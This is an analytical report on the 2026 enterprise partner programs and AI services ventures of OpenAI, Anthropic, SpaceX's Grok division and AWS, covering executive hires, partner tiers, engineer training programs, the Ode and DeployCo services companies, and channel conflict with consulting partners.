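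Kapase and Larson both ran partner programs at the software companies VMware and Snowflake before joining Google Cloud, where they helped create the partner program that opened in January 2026. Kapase launched Snowflake's first program, and Larson led the design of its partner network and online portal. VMware had more than 80,000 partners when Larson worked on its programs. This experience helps explain how OpenAI could set up conventional tiers, specializations and marketing funds within months.

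Kane, Guillen and Adae joined a program that was already running. Kane worked at Microsoft and Amazon, where he managed partnerships with software vendors, before joining Google Cloud, according to Haranas (2026), in *OpenAI Hires Another Google Cloud Global Partner Executive*. He now leads the team that works with Google Cloud to sell OpenAI's products. Adae spent eight years at AWS, and his new job includes OpenAI's partnership with AWS in his region, according to Haranas (2026), in *5 Big OpenAI Partner Executive Hires From AWS And Google Cloud*.

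Guillen has also worked for a partner, Eliza, where he spent a short time between leaving AWS in April, after more than eight years there, and joining OpenAI. He should know what partners find difficult about dealing with an AI developer. Eliza's competitors may wonder whether OpenAI will now favor Eliza, although nobody has reported any favoritism.

Hiring well-known channel executives can also attract firms that know them. An unnamed executive at a Google Cloud partner told Haranas that he was sorry to see Larson go and was now more interested in OpenAI's program. Justin Copie, who runs the AWS partner Innovative Solutions, said the hires gave him confidence in building a partnership with OpenAI. Copie also has a commercial reason to welcome the hires, because his company plans to move customers' OpenAI workloads from Microsoft's cloud to Amazon's.

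### A new head of revenue

Rajic's job is much wider than the partner program. On August 13, OpenAI (2026) named him to lead its whole revenue organization, and he started on August 24. He came from Wiz, a security company that Google bought for $32 billion in 2026, and had earlier held senior posts at the software companies Zscaler and AppDynamics. His former colleagues told Fortune (2026) that he treats sales mainly as a science. He follows MEDDPICC, essentially a checklist of what a salesperson must learn about a deal, including who controls the budget and how the customer will decide.

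He replaced Denise Dresser, a former chief executive of Slack, who had held the post for less than a year. Dresser wrote that she had decided to leave for other opportunities (Axios, *OpenAI replaces revenue lead as Greg Brockman builds his presence*, 2026), but Fortune's sources suggested that OpenAI had let her go (Garfinkle, *OpenAI's new revenue chief has a simple mission*, 2026). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had taken over the revenue organization only in early July, after Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, left to focus on her health.

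The partner program therefore opened during a change in sales leadership. This matters to partners because they need OpenAI's salespeople for co-selling, which the head of sales can encourage or discourage through the targets he sets. Kapase told Haranas that Rajic was "incredibly partner-oriented" and that McCarthy was too, but she would be unlikely to criticize two senior colleagues in public. The share of OpenAI's large contracts that involve a partner, now and a year from now, would be better evidence.

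Rajic has been hiring people he knows. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires Brian McCarthy from SpaceX as its VP of worldwide sales* that McCarthy worked for Rajic at AppDynamics in 2017 and 2018. A source told her that Rajic had also recruited two sales executives from Snowflake. OpenAI created McCarthy's post for him and told him to expand the sales force and win more large customers, including overseas.

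Anthropic's program has had steadier leadership under Corfield, whose background is in business applications, while most of OpenAI's partner executives come from cloud providers. OpenAI also hired McCarthy, SpaceX's head of revenue, announcing the move five weeks before SpaceX opened its partner network for Grok. McCarthy had joined SpaceX only in August, when it bought the coding-tool maker Cursor.

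## SpaceX's Super Intelligence Partner Network for Grok

SpaceX opened its partner network for Grok on October 22, 2026, three months after OpenAI opened its program and seven months after Anthropic did. The company had already taken steps toward a channel for Starlink, its satellite internet service. As Kovar noted, SpaceX told investors in May that it had assembled sales and engineering teams for Starlink in aviation, shipping and land transport. Much of the Grok program came instead from Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX bought over the summer and that already had partners.

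### Transformation Partners and Marketplace Partners

Transformation Partners, the program's consultancies and integrators, use forward deployed engineers to roll out Grok across a customer's company. Coforge, an Indian IT services firm, announced that it had joined them two weeks after the launch. It plans to build Grok applications for particular industries and integrate them with clients' existing systems, according to Business Standard's *Coforge joins SpaceX partner network to deploy Grok solutions for clients* (2026). A Coforge unit called Momentum Blue will place teams of engineers and AI agents inside client organizations and link their work to agreed business targets.

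Coforge disclosed no financial details. If its fee depends on meeting those targets, it shares the risk that Grok underperforms, but the client bears all of that risk if Coforge bills for its engineers' time.

Another member, zeb, relies more on software. Its product Substrate, which zeb calls an autonomous deployment engine, is meant to introduce SpaceXSI's technology at a company, connect it to existing operations and expand its use. EconoTimes' *zeb Says It Joined SpaceX Super Intelligence Partner Network* (2026) reports that zeb named no customers and gave no measured results, so there is no evidence yet of how much of the engineers' work Substrate can replace.

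Marketplace Partners build the plugins and integrations that let Grok work with tools customers already have. Snowflake and Databricks, which sell software for storing and analyzing company data, are early members of the network and seem likely to fit this branch. For example, a sales manager might want to know which customers are buying less than last year. If Grok is connected to the company's database, it can query the sales records to answer her, so she doesn't have to export them and upload them to Grok. The software vendor builds the connection once and can offer it to all its customers, whereas a Transformation Partner has to send engineers to each new client.

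SpaceX ranks both software vendors and services firms, while Anthropic's tiers cover only services firms. A software vendor may find it easier to advertise its standing with SpaceX than with Anthropic, if customers know what the rank means.

### The tiers and their benefits

Each kind of partner has three tiers. Kovar wrote that a Transformation Partner's tier depends on its experience and on customer success. Scott Blahauvietz of the integrator Ahead told him that the tiers are based on "capability, engineers, and some customer metrics as we go forward". Kovar did not report the tiers' names or the requirements for reaching them, and SpaceX did not respond when CRN asked to discuss the program.

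"Customer success" could mean that customers are satisfied, that they saved money or that they use Grok heavily. Satisfaction or savings would help a new customer judge the quality of a partner's work, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI measures in its tiers. Heavy use would mostly help SpaceX identify the partners that bring in revenue. Blahauvietz's "as we go forward" suggests that SpaceX is still working out these metrics. If so, the first tiers probably depend mainly on a firm's engineers and past projects. Neither he nor Kovar mentioned sales performance, one of OpenAI's four criteria.

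Some members also call themselves Launch Partners, which is not one of the tiers. SpaceXSI used the term for firms it featured in its announcement. EconoTimes found Bain, Databricks, Nvidia and Snowflake there but not zeb, which also uses the title. The claim by zeb could still be true, because SpaceXSI presented the featured firms as only some of its launch partners. The title shows that a firm joined early but doesn't indicate its skill with Grok.

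SpaceXSI promises members training, tools and support for work with shared customers. Its description of these benefits doesn't include a sum of money, whereas Anthropic announced $100 million and OpenAI $150 million. SpaceX would probably have announced a comparable amount if it had set one aside, since a large figure helps to recruit partners. It may still pay toward individual projects, but a small integrator deciding whether to train ten people on Grok has less information about funding than it would with either rival.

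### What the launch figures count

SpaceXSI said more than 130 companies took part in the program's early-access phase. That total includes both services firms and software vendors, and SpaceXSI didn't say how many of each. It also includes firms such as Ahead that were Cursor partners before the purchase, so the number of companies that sought out Grok is smaller.

SpaceX's count is far below the 2,500 partners OpenAI had in November, but OpenAI's program had been open for four months by then, while SpaceX's count was taken before its program formally opened. A fairer comparison would use SpaceX's membership in late February 2027, when its network will also have been open for four months.

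SpaceXSI also said that engineers at more than 30 organizations had trained through its Forward Deployed Engineer accreditation program. That figure counts organizations, so it doesn't show how many engineers trained. SpaceXSI said "trained" rather than "accredited", so some of these engineers may not have earned the credential.

Thirty organizations would be a little under a quarter of the 130 early members, but software vendors have less need for engineers trained by SpaceX. If 65 of the early members were services firms, nearly half of those firms had trained engineers; if 100 were, about 30% did. Unless services firms were a small minority, many of them joined before any of their engineers had completed SpaceX's training. This matters to customers because Transformation Partners are supposed to work through trained engineers.

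The announcement's other claims are harder to assess. SpaceXSI said partners were already helping customers "from startups to Fortune 20 companies" (the 20 largest American companies by revenue), but for a large company this could mean installing Grok for all its employees or running a trial with one team of programmers. SpaceXSI also reported growing adoption of Marketplace Partners' products, without saying how many customers used them.

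### How SpaceX came to own Cursor

SpaceX assembled its AI business quickly, mostly in 2026:

- **February:** SpaceX bought xAI, the company that made Grok, in exchange for stock.
- **April:** SpaceX and Cursor agreed to work together. Cursor gained the use of Colossus, SpaceX's supercomputer, to train its models.
- **May:** Elon Musk announced that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company and that SpaceX's AI work would carry the name SpaceXAI, as Ashraf (2026), in *SpaceXAI Takes Off*, reported.
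- **July:** SpaceX and Cursor jointly introduced Grok 4.5, a model for coding, office work and tasks that an AI agent carries out in several steps.
- **August:** SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, paying $60 billion in stock.
- **October:** SpaceX opened the partner network under the division's current name, SpaceX Super Intelligence.

Cursor gave SpaceX a way to reach customers. In April, SpaceX praised both Cursor's product and its "distribution to expert software engineers," according to Tech Newsday's *SpaceX partners with Cursor to expand AI coding efforts* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) described coding tools as a large and growing source of revenue for companies such as Anthropic, and expected the partnership to give SpaceX a bigger share of that market.

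SpaceX needed help selling Grok. When Grok 4.5 came out, The Information judged that SpaceX was late to the market for coding models, but that the release showed it was still trying to build a regular AI business as well as rent out computing. Renting out computing still mattered more in October, as the division's profit in the latest quarter came mainly from computing deals at its Memphis data center, according to 凤凰网's *SpaceX联手英伟达等130多家公司，部署并改进Grok AI系统* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage. SpaceX can sign such deals with a few large customers, but to sell Grok to thousands of ordinary companies, it needs far more people, either on its own staff or at partners.

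### Cursor's influence on the program

Blahauvietz told Kovar that Ahead entered SpaceX's program because it had been a Cursor partner before the purchase. He didn't think SpaceX's AI business had "a very mature partner program" of its own, and he attributed much of what it has done since then to what Cursor brought.

He speaks for one firm, which came from Cursor's side, so he would have seen more of Cursor's contribution than of any separate work by SpaceX. He also has a commercial interest in the program's success, though that gives him little reason to credit Cursor over SpaceX.

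Other evidence supports him. The executive in charge appears to be Ashley Hickey, whom Kovar identified from her LinkedIn profile. She was Cursor's director of North America channels and now holds the same title at SpaceX. Before Cursor, she held channel posts at the data security companies Cyera and Rubrik. Her title covers only North America, so she may share responsibility for the worldwide program.

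Several partners also describe the network mainly in terms of coding. In SpaceXSI's announcement, Bain described a shift "from AI-assisted to AI-led software development". Tech Mahindra, another Indian IT services firm, announced a deal with SpaceXSI on the day of the launch. Rediff's *Tech Mahindra And SpaceXSI Join Forces For AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) reports that the firm plans to help companies modernize old applications and deliver software faster, and calls SpaceXSI an "AI coding platform". That description fits Cursor but leaves out SpaceXSI's chatbot, customer service agents and video generation.

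The program also extends beyond coding. Coforge wants to use Grok in customer service and business applications. Blahauvietz expects SpaceX to combine Cursor's tools more closely with Grok and then look for uses in large companies. Ahead already helps its clients use AI throughout software development, from planning to testing, and he hopes to add Grok's ability to automate other work.

### The deal with Fabric Group

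SpaceX was recruiting partners before the October launch. It signed a multi-year agreement with Fabric Group, an Australian digital consultancy, while its AI business was still called SpaceXAI, which places the deal between May and October. Fabric was one of its first official partners in the Asia-Pacific region, according to Space Connect's *SpaceX’s SpaceXAI names Fabric Group as strategic partner in Asia-Pacific*. SpaceXAI had chosen Australia as one of the first countries outside the United States for its "channel partner program", so the October launch formalized and extended an existing program.

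This qualifies Blahauvietz's account, because SpaceX had a program of some kind before it introduced the network. But the Fabric deal was also about coding. Simon Green, SpaceXAI's president for Asia-Pacific and Japan, said that individual programmers in Australia had already taken up the company's product without a sales campaign, and that the next step was to change how large organizations build software. His description fits a coding tool much better than a general chatbot. SpaceX may have been using Cursor's existing channel under its own name, or building a similar one while waiting to complete the purchase.

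Fabric agreed to train and certify its entire engineering workforce. For a consultancy, this is a larger commitment than joining a free program, because engineers don't bill clients while they train. The agreement also shows that SpaceX was offering partners some form of certification before the network opened.

Laurent Behan, Fabric's chief executive, said the firm has been technology neutral since its founding and helps clients choose the right tools. Staying neutral will be harder once all its engineers hold one vendor's credential, because Fabric will be able to start a SpaceX project immediately but may have to train people for a competing tool. The tool that suits its staff may not be the best one for the client. Fabric can reduce this problem by keeping some engineers qualified in rival products.

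Behan also said that clients now want to experiment quickly instead of committing to large, multiyear programs. If he is right, partners will have to win many small projects. A coding tool suits that approach because a client can give it to one team of programmers for a month and compare their output with another team's, without first connecting the model to every system in the company.

### From Cursor to Grok Build

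DevOps.com reported in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build...* (2026) that SpaceX had renamed Cursor to Grok Build by early December. Partners already knew the name in October, when Tech Mahindra said it would use its expertise in Grok Build to make programmers more productive.

The new name could mislead customers about which model they are using. Cursor grew popular as a tool that let programmers choose among models from several developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Blahauvietz told Kovar in October that Ahead could combine SpaceXSI's coding assistant with a model from a large cloud provider, so buyers didn't have to rely on Grok alone.

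Support for several models makes the product easier for partners to sell. An integrator can offer it to a company that prefers Claude, and SpaceX can earn money from the tool even when a rival supplies the model. The client can also change models later without retraining its programmers on a new tool. A consultancy such as Fabric takes less risk by certifying every engineer on this kind of tool than on one tied to a single developer's models.

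SpaceX has reasons to limit that choice over time. Every request that goes to Claude may bring Anthropic revenue that SpaceX could have earned from Grok, and SpaceX could steer programmers toward Grok by making it the default or the cheapest option. The closer integration that Blahauvietz expects might have the same effect even if SpaceX keeps offering other models. A company that values the choice should have it written into its contract, along with a requirement that SpaceX give notice if it plans to remove a model.

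### Security and customer data

SpaceXSI's summary of the program doesn't mention security or customer data. Tech Mahindra says its service will let organizations adopt AI coding while meeting their governance, security and compliance requirements. This is a seller's general assurance and doesn't show what SpaceX requires of its partners.

The question matters to Kelly Yeh, whose Virginia firm, Phalanx Technology Group, does infrastructure and security work. He hasn't yet joined the network but plans to try Grok on a data lake, a single store for data from many of a company's systems. A model connected to a data lake can answer questions that no single system could, but the connection also makes mistakes in access control more serious. If it doesn't enforce each employee's permissions, a question about staffing could return everyone's salary.

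Coding tools carry a similar risk. When a programmer asks a tool to fix a bug, it sends the relevant code to a model. If that model comes from another developer, the code may pass through a second company's systems under different terms. The partner's engineers may also be able to see the code while working inside the client's organization.

A client needs to know whether SpaceX can store its code or train models on it, which outside models the tool can call, what the partner's staff can see, and who pays if data leaks. Before connecting Grok to a client's records, an integrator should check whether SpaceX's terms make the integrator liable for most third-party claims over its projects, as Anthropic's do.

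## Engineers who install AI at customers, and the developers' own services companies

Engineers who connect a model to a client's records are increasingly called forward deployed engineers (FDEs). Orosz (2025), in *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?*, traced the role to the data-analysis company Palantir, which until 2016 employed more FDEs than ordinary software engineers. He defines an FDE as someone who alternates between the customer's teams and the teams that build the vendor's product. For example, an FDE might discover at one bank that the product handles scanned tables badly, then go back and help fix it for every customer. An FDE at an outside integrator also works with the customer's teams but has no product team to return to.

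### From choosing a task to daily use

Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) gives the example of a group of physician practices whose clinicians lose hours each day to notes, billing codes, compliance reviews and prior authorizations (an insurer's advance approval of a treatment). If the group wanted help with the authorizations, the work might follow the order below, which is largely that of the typical project OpenAI (2026) described when it launched its own services company. The details about authorizations are invented.

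1. The engineers look for tasks where a model could save the most, and the customer's managers help them pick a few. Authorizations are a good candidate because there are many of them and a person can check each request before it goes out.
2. The engineers sit with the clinicians and the IT staff. They may learn that writing a request takes five minutes but finding the test results takes twenty, so a tool that only writes would miss most of the problem.
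3. They build a first version that finds the results, reads the insurer's rules and drafts the request inside software the staff already use.
4. They run it on several hundred old requests and compare its drafts with the ones the insurer accepted. Then they sort the mistakes by cause and fix the most common ones.
5. They take the system through the customer's security review, which settles what records it can open, what it logs and when it must stop and ask a person.
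6. One practice starts using the system. The engineers train the staff, watch the errors and the cost, and extend it to the other practices. Before they leave, someone at the customer or at an integrator has to take over the upkeep.

OpenAI usually puts one to five engineers on a project for a few months to several years, according to 赵's *全力推动企业部署AI！微软之后，OpenAI成立“FDE公司*, a Chinese report that draws on The Wall Street Journal. The report also describes a project at the Spanish bank BBVA, where staff had spent months on a tool for analyzing credit risk. An OpenAI engineer showed them a different design in which some AI agents check the output of others, and the tool's accuracy rose from under 60% to 80%.

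That is a large gain from one engineer, and it shows why companies pay for this help. But BBVA has an interest in praising the work because it is an investor in OpenAI's services company. At 80%, the tool is still wrong one time in five, so a loan officer would have to check its answers until it improves.

### Anthropic's residency

On October 2, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would spend $100 million to train 10,000 engineers by the end of 2027 to install AI at customers. It calls them Frontier Deployed Engineers. *Anthropic Invests $100M Into Frontier Deployed Engineer Residency* (Millward, 2026) reports that they train in a 12-week residency, the first program of the new Claude Frontier Academy. Anthropic modeled the residency on medical training, in which new doctors learn from practicing ones, rehearse on realistic cases and earn credentials by passing assessments.

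Engineers need a nomination from their employer, which must first check with its Anthropic account team that it is eligible. Anthropic wants senior software engineers who still do hands-on work, communicate well, have built things with language models and have helped other people adopt AI. They don't need experience with AI agents, but each must have a named Claude project to lead back at work.

Residents spend the first three days in person with Anthropic's engineers and licensed instructors, working through simulated installations at large companies. The groups meet in San Francisco, New York and London. On the fourth day, each resident completes a graded exercise on a new scenario and receives the title of Claude FDE Resident.

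During the 12-week residency, participants lead real Claude projects at their own organizations. They must build on company data and get through security reviews, with support from Anthropic's engineers. Those who pass a final assessment earn a Claude Frontier Deployed Engineer badge, which covers a whole job, while OpenAI's badges each cover a single skill. Anthropic expects to award the first badges in early 2027.

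This assessment is a much better test than Anthropic's multiple-choice certifications because a resident has to get her own employer's security staff to approve a system, and they have no reason to be lenient. A customer should still ask whether the resident's project reached daily use, since an engineer might pass with a project that later stalled.

If Anthropic spends the whole $100 million on 10,000 engineers, it will spend $10,000 on each. That could pay for four days of teaching and some support afterwards, but not for the engineers' time. An engineer on $200,000 a year earns about $46,000 in 12 weeks, so the employer probably bears most of the cost. In return, the employer gets a project that it probably wanted anyway.

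The schedule looks harder to meet than the budget. To finish by the end of 2027, the last residents must start their 12 weeks by about October 8, 53 weeks after the announcement. Anthropic would have to start an average of nearly 190 engineers a week, or more than 60 in each of the three cities. It has some experience with large numbers, since about 4,000 people have completed Basecamp, an intensive course with the same curriculum that Anthropic's own applied AI staff follow. But the residency is still in early access, so the weekly number will have to be much higher later, and Anthropic will probably need more cities.

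Anthropic could also reach 10,000 sooner by counting everyone who finishes the first four days. Residents have completed a simulation, but to earn the badge they must also lead a real project and pass the final assessment.

Corfield has set a high standard for the program, saying "This isn't just do the test and you're an FDE" in Millward (2026), *Anthropic’s Steve Corfield On Claude Frontier Academy, Adding 10,000 AI Engineers*. He also worried about other companies that announce huge training numbers without saying what the people will do. Anthropic's own target creates similar pressure to favor numbers over quality. If it falls behind in mid-2027, it can miss the target, make the assessment easier or admit weaker candidates, and outsiders would notice only the missed target.

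The residency takes engineers from customers as well as partners. Accenture, Bain, Capgemini and Deloitte have people in it, as do Commonwealth Bank of Australia, Morgan Stanley and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk. Corfield said customers' own staff know their systems, data and constraints. A bank with its own trained engineers may start more projects and hire partners for some of them, but it will need less help with each project and will be quicker to spot poor work.

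### Training at OpenAI, SpaceX and AWS

OpenAI's closest equivalent is Forward Deployed Experts, a pilot that offers headquarters training to Elite partners working on complicated installations. Kapase told CRN in June that she wanted these partners to work "as an extension of our team", so the training includes OpenAI's methods and when to call in its engineers.

Anthropic selects individual engineers and projects, and says that small specialist firms are welcome. OpenAI selects firms by tier, so a talented engineer at a Select partner must wait until her employer rises two tiers. *IBM consultants will deploy OpenAI services* (Greiner, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also trained engineers for IBM's consulting business under an alliance announced in August.

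SpaceXSI's launch figures for its accreditation don't show whether an engineer has to build anything to earn it, which is what a customer most needs to know. A company considering a Transformation Partner should ask what the accreditation tests and which of the partner's engineers hold it.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has published more about its tests. It set up a $1 billion forward deployed engineering organization in late June and introduced credentials for partners' engineers in October. Haranas (2026), in *AWS’ $1B FDE Push*, described three subjects, each with two levels called Validated and Advanced:

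- Ground covers the customer's data and systems, and what its business terms mean. An agent can't total last month's sales correctly if two departments define a sale differently.
- Orchestrate covers the agents and their tools, including what each agent may do and how it recovers when a step fails.
- Prove covers testing, monitoring, security and human control.

Engineers earn these credentials by doing tasks in test environments that AWS sets up. Anthropic's residency also requires engineers to show they can do the work, but it goes further by requiring a project at their own organization.

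In late November AWS added a credential for firms, the FDE Competency. A firm must already be in one of the upper tiers of AWS partners, hold AWS's AI and data competencies, employ credentialed engineers and have completed work for AWS customers. It must also have built a reusable set of tools for such projects, which it keeps. AWS expects these projects to reach production in 45 to 90 days, whether its own engineers or a partner's do the work, according to *AWS Unleashes New FDE Competency To Get Agentic AI Into Production* (Haranas, 2026).

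Joshua Bushman of the integrator World Wide Technology thought that was possible because, he said, the customer has already decided where the system will run and which model to use by the time AWS brings in its engineers. A company that still has to choose between Claude and Grok would need extra time. Anthropic's 12 weeks (84 days) are near the top of AWS's range, while OpenAI's longest projects last years. These differences probably depend more on the size of the job and on when each company starts counting than on how fast its engineers work.

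### Ode, the company Anthropic set up with investors

Anthropic also helped create a company that sells this work. It announced the venture on May 4, 2026, with the private equity firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs. Anthropic (2026) described it as a standalone firm with some Anthropic engineers on its team. The other backers include Apollo, General Atlantic, Leonard Green, Sequoia Capital and GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund.

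The investors committed about $1.5 billion in total. Anthropic, Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman are each putting in around $300 million and Goldman Sachs about $150 million, according to CRN's *OpenAI Debuts $4B AI Services Company As Rival Anthropic Builds Its Own*. That leaves about $450 million from the other investors.

Private equity firms bring customers as well as money. They own companies that they hope to make more profitable and sell, and Ode's backers together have ties to hundreds of businesses. If a Blackstone-owned manufacturer installs Claude successfully, Blackstone could benefit from both the manufacturer's profits and its own stake in Ode. The manufacturer's managers might find it awkward to hire one of Ode's rivals, even if the rival were better.

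Anthropic said the new firm would serve mid-sized companies, such as community banks and regional health systems, that can't build these systems alone. In May the firm bought Fractional AI, a consultancy whose founders now run the combined business, with Chris Taylor as chief executive and Eddie Siegel as chief technology officer. Hellman & Friedman (2026) introduced the firm as Ode with Anthropic on July 15.

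By August, Ode had roughly 100 engineers, more than half of them former startup founders (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic's Ode buys the consultancy Casper Studios*). They use Claude first but turn to rival models where Claude doesn't fit. Ode's independence is limited, though, as Fractional ended its 11-month partnership with OpenAI when the sale closed.

Ode announced its purchase of Casper Studios on August 20 but did not give a price. Ode builds custom systems for the hardest problems, while Casper does smaller and more numerous jobs, such as connecting Claude to the software a client's staff already use. Casper was a member of the Claude Partner Network and had reached Select, the first full tier, in June (Millward, 2026, *Anthropic-Affiliated AI Services Company Ode Acquires Casper Studios*).

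Both firms had already worked for Sphera, whose product helps companies manage their operations. Ode built an internal tool for Sphera, and Casper automated work in customer support, consulting and project planning. Ode says this reduced bottlenecks from time-consuming tasks by 70%, which could mean fewer hours, shorter delays or fewer stuck tasks.

Such differences will matter more if Ode persuades clients to pay for results. The Information's *Anthropic’s PE-Backed Venture, Ode, Pushes to Get Paid for AI Results* reported that Ode wants to charge this way, and that the new ventures were still working out how to charge and how to hire enough engineers. A client that agrees to pay for fewer bottlenecks should first agree with Ode on how to count them.

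### The OpenAI Deployment Company

OpenAI launched its services business, the OpenAI Deployment Company (DeployCo), on May 11, a week after Anthropic's announcement. DeployCo started with more than $4 billion from 19 investment firms, consultancies and integrators. The private equity firm TPG leads the group, and Brookfield is putting in $500 million. The consultancies Bain and McKinsey and the integrator Capgemini also invested.

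The deal valued DeployCo at $10 billion before the new money, guaranteed investors a minimum return of 17.5%, and capped their profits, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches AI consulting arm valued at $14 billion* (2026). If that return is annual, a $4 billion investment would have to return $700 million a year. These terms are closer to those of an expensive loan than of an ordinary stake in a consultancy. OpenAI apparently accepted them to get a large services company quickly.

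DeployCo has also grown by buying firms. It first agreed to buy Tomoro, a London consultancy with about 150 engineers and deployment specialists, whose clients included the supermarket chain Tesco, the airline Virgin Atlantic and the games company Supercell. In July it agreed to buy Northslope, which builds AI systems for companies, for an undisclosed price. Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI buys Northslope to sell AI adoption, not models* that the deal would add hundreds of engineers but still needed regulatory approval.

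Some of OpenAI's in-house engineers are joining DeployCo temporarily to help it expand. DeployCo's chief technology officer, Arnaud Fournier, previously led OpenAI's team of more than 100 FDEs. 赵 reported that after the Northslope deal, DeployCo was still choosing its first customers and planned to favor companies that had worked with OpenAI for a long time. It will have many candidates, because its investors and consulting partners sponsor more than 2,000 businesses.

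| | Ode | OpenAI Deployment Company |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | May 4, 2026 | May 11, 2026 |
| Capital | About $1.5 billion | More than $4 billion |
| Ownership | Standalone, with Anthropic among the founding investors | OpenAI holds a majority and controls it |
| Main outside backers | Blackstone, Hellman & Friedman, Goldman Sachs | TPG, Advent, Bain Capital, Brookfield |
| Purchases | Fractional AI, Casper Studios | Tomoro, Northslope |
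| Engineers | About 100 before Casper | Hundreds, including Northslope |
| Target customers | Mid-sized companies | At first, long-standing OpenAI customers |

Goldman Sachs invested in both, so it can profit whichever developer wins more of this business.

It is unclear whether SpaceX has a services company of this kind. If it leaves installation to its Transformation Partners, it can tell integrators that, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, it doesn't own a stake in a company that competes with them.

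### Whether the developers compete with their partners

The services companies do the same work as many members of the partner programs. Lichtenberg (2026) wrote in *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* that the venture put Anthropic in direct competition with the world's largest consulting firms.

When Anthropic announced the venture, it said that integrators in the Claude Partner Network lead this work for the largest enterprises and that the new firm would extend it to mid-sized ones. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, added that demand for Claude was "significantly outpacing any single delivery model".

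This should reassure Accenture, Deloitte and PwC, which the announcement names. It should be much less reassuring to a 20-person member of the network that serves community banks, because Ode wants those clients too. Ode's team includes Anthropic engineers, its name includes Anthropic's, and it was also due to join the partner network. Ode may not keep to this division at the top of the market either, since Dina described its teams going into large companies.

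Deal registration also becomes riskier for small partners, because Anthropic now owns part of Ode, which might want the same customers. Anthropic could ease this worry by promising that Ode's staff will never see the registrations.

Corfield told Millward that Anthropic's investment in FDEs doesn't take work away from partners. "We're a small organization from a head count perspective", he said, adding that the goal was to grow through partners. Head counts support his claim for now, since Accenture alone is training about 300 times as many people on Claude as Ode had engineers in August.

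But Ode employs most of its engineers itself, so Anthropic's headcount is the wrong measure. Ode can also grow much faster than Anthropic could by hiring, because it has $1.5 billion and has already bought two firms. That sum is 15 times what Anthropic committed to its partner network for 2026, and DeployCo's $4 billion is about 27 times OpenAI's $150 million partner fund. The sums aren't fully comparable, because investors in the services companies expect their money back with a profit, while the partner funds are an expense. Still, the services companies have far more to spend on engineers and acquisitions than the programs have for helping partners.

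Tony Olzak of Trace3, by contrast, told Millward that the vendors' few engineers get a first project working, and that the customer then needs a firm like his to build on it across the company and combine it with other suppliers' products. He called the vendors' investment a "demand driver" for the whole channel. This is plausible, because after a team of five automates one department's work, many other departments might want the same.

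Olzak isn't neutral, though, because Trace3 is an Anthropic partner that wants to rise quickly through Anthropic's program. As Millward pointed out, funds run by Apollo bought Trace3 in 2025. Apollo also backs Ode, so Trace3's owner has invested in both sides of the supposed conflict.

Russell Goodenough of the Canadian integrator CGI, a partner of both Anthropic and OpenAI, also saw room for everyone. But he told CRN that CGI wanted to beat newer AI consultancies to one of the largest jobs in the field, replacing the software that runs a company's finances and supplies. He believed CGI's security record and independence from any one vendor would persuade large clients to choose it.

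AWS's partners offer firmer evidence that a vendor's engineers can bring partners work. Jay Modh, chief executive of Intuitive.AI, told Haranas that his firm had placed about 42 engineers on very large projects in one month while selling and investing jointly with AWS. Bushman expects AWS to bring World Wide Technology into AWS-led projects and help pay for them.

The same may not happen with Ode and DeployCo. AWS earns most of its money from computing, so it still earns money whenever a customer uses a system that a partner's engineers installed, and it loses little by letting the partner keep the installation fee. Anthropic and OpenAI are in a similar position with their models, but the outside investors in their services companies expect a profit from the installation work itself. Once Ode's engineers have finished a first project at a hospital, they have good reason to bid for the second,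 which Olzak expects the partner to get.

The consultancies that invested in DeployCo have accepted some of this risk. Axios suggested that either Bain, Capgemini and McKinsey will learn about OpenAI's plans and pass what they learn on to clients, or OpenAI has persuaded them to help pay for their own replacement. Both could be right. If the guaranteed return applies to them too, they would earn something from DeployCo's success, though probably much less than they would lose if DeployCo took many of their clients. Capgemini has also hedged by sending engineers to Anthropic's residency.

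These partners have little reason to complain in public, because they depend on the vendors for training, funding and introductions to customers. A firm that criticized Ode might worry about its next promotion. So their friendly comments are weak evidence of what most partners think, especially the small ones that serve mid-sized clients.

Ruba Borno, who runs AWS's partner business, told Haranas that demand for these engineers exceeded supply. While that lasts, a partner that loses one project to Ode can probably find another. But Anthropic wants to train 10,000 more engineers by the end of 2027, and Ode and DeployCo have plenty of money to hire. If supply catches up, the small firms in the Claude Partner Network will probably feel the competition first.

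## Which firms joined, and why many joined more than one

The consultancy Bain & Company works with all three developers, while Accenture and PwC work with Anthropic and OpenAI. Evidently none of the developers requires its largest partners to work with it exclusively. Smaller firms have made more varied choices, partly because few can afford a separate team for every model.

### Named members of each program

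The table shows who has publicly confirmed each partnership. "Both" means the developer and the firm have each confirmed it, and "Press" means the evidence is a news report.

| Firm | Kind | Anthropic | OpenAI | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bain & Company | Consultancy | Both | Both | Both |
| BCG | Consultancy | | Both | |
| McKinsey | Consultancy | | Developer | |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Consultancy | | | Press |
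| PwC | Accounting and consulting | Both | Firm | |
| Deloitte | Accounting and consulting | Developer | | |
| KPMG | Accounting and consulting | | Firm | |
| Accenture | Systems integrator | Both | Both | |
| CGI | Systems integrator | Press | Press | |
| Capgemini | Systems integrator | Developer | | |
| Caylent | Systems integrator | Firm | | |
| Trace3 | Systems integrator | Press | | |
| Eliza | Systems integrator | | Both | |
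| Ahead | Systems integrator | | | Firm |
| Coforge | Systems integrator | | | Firm |
| Tech Mahindra | Systems integrator | | | Firm |
| EPAM | Systems integrator | | | Press |
| Galatiq | Systems integrator | | | Press |
| NTT Data | Systems integrator | | | Press |
| Databricks | Software vendor | | | Developer |
| Snowflake | Software vendor | | | Developer |
| Nvidia | Chipmaker | | | Developer |
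| Apollo | Investment firm | | | Press |

A firm with an empty cell may still have joined, because firms can join without announcing it. Most of SpaceX's 130 early members, for example, remain unnamed.

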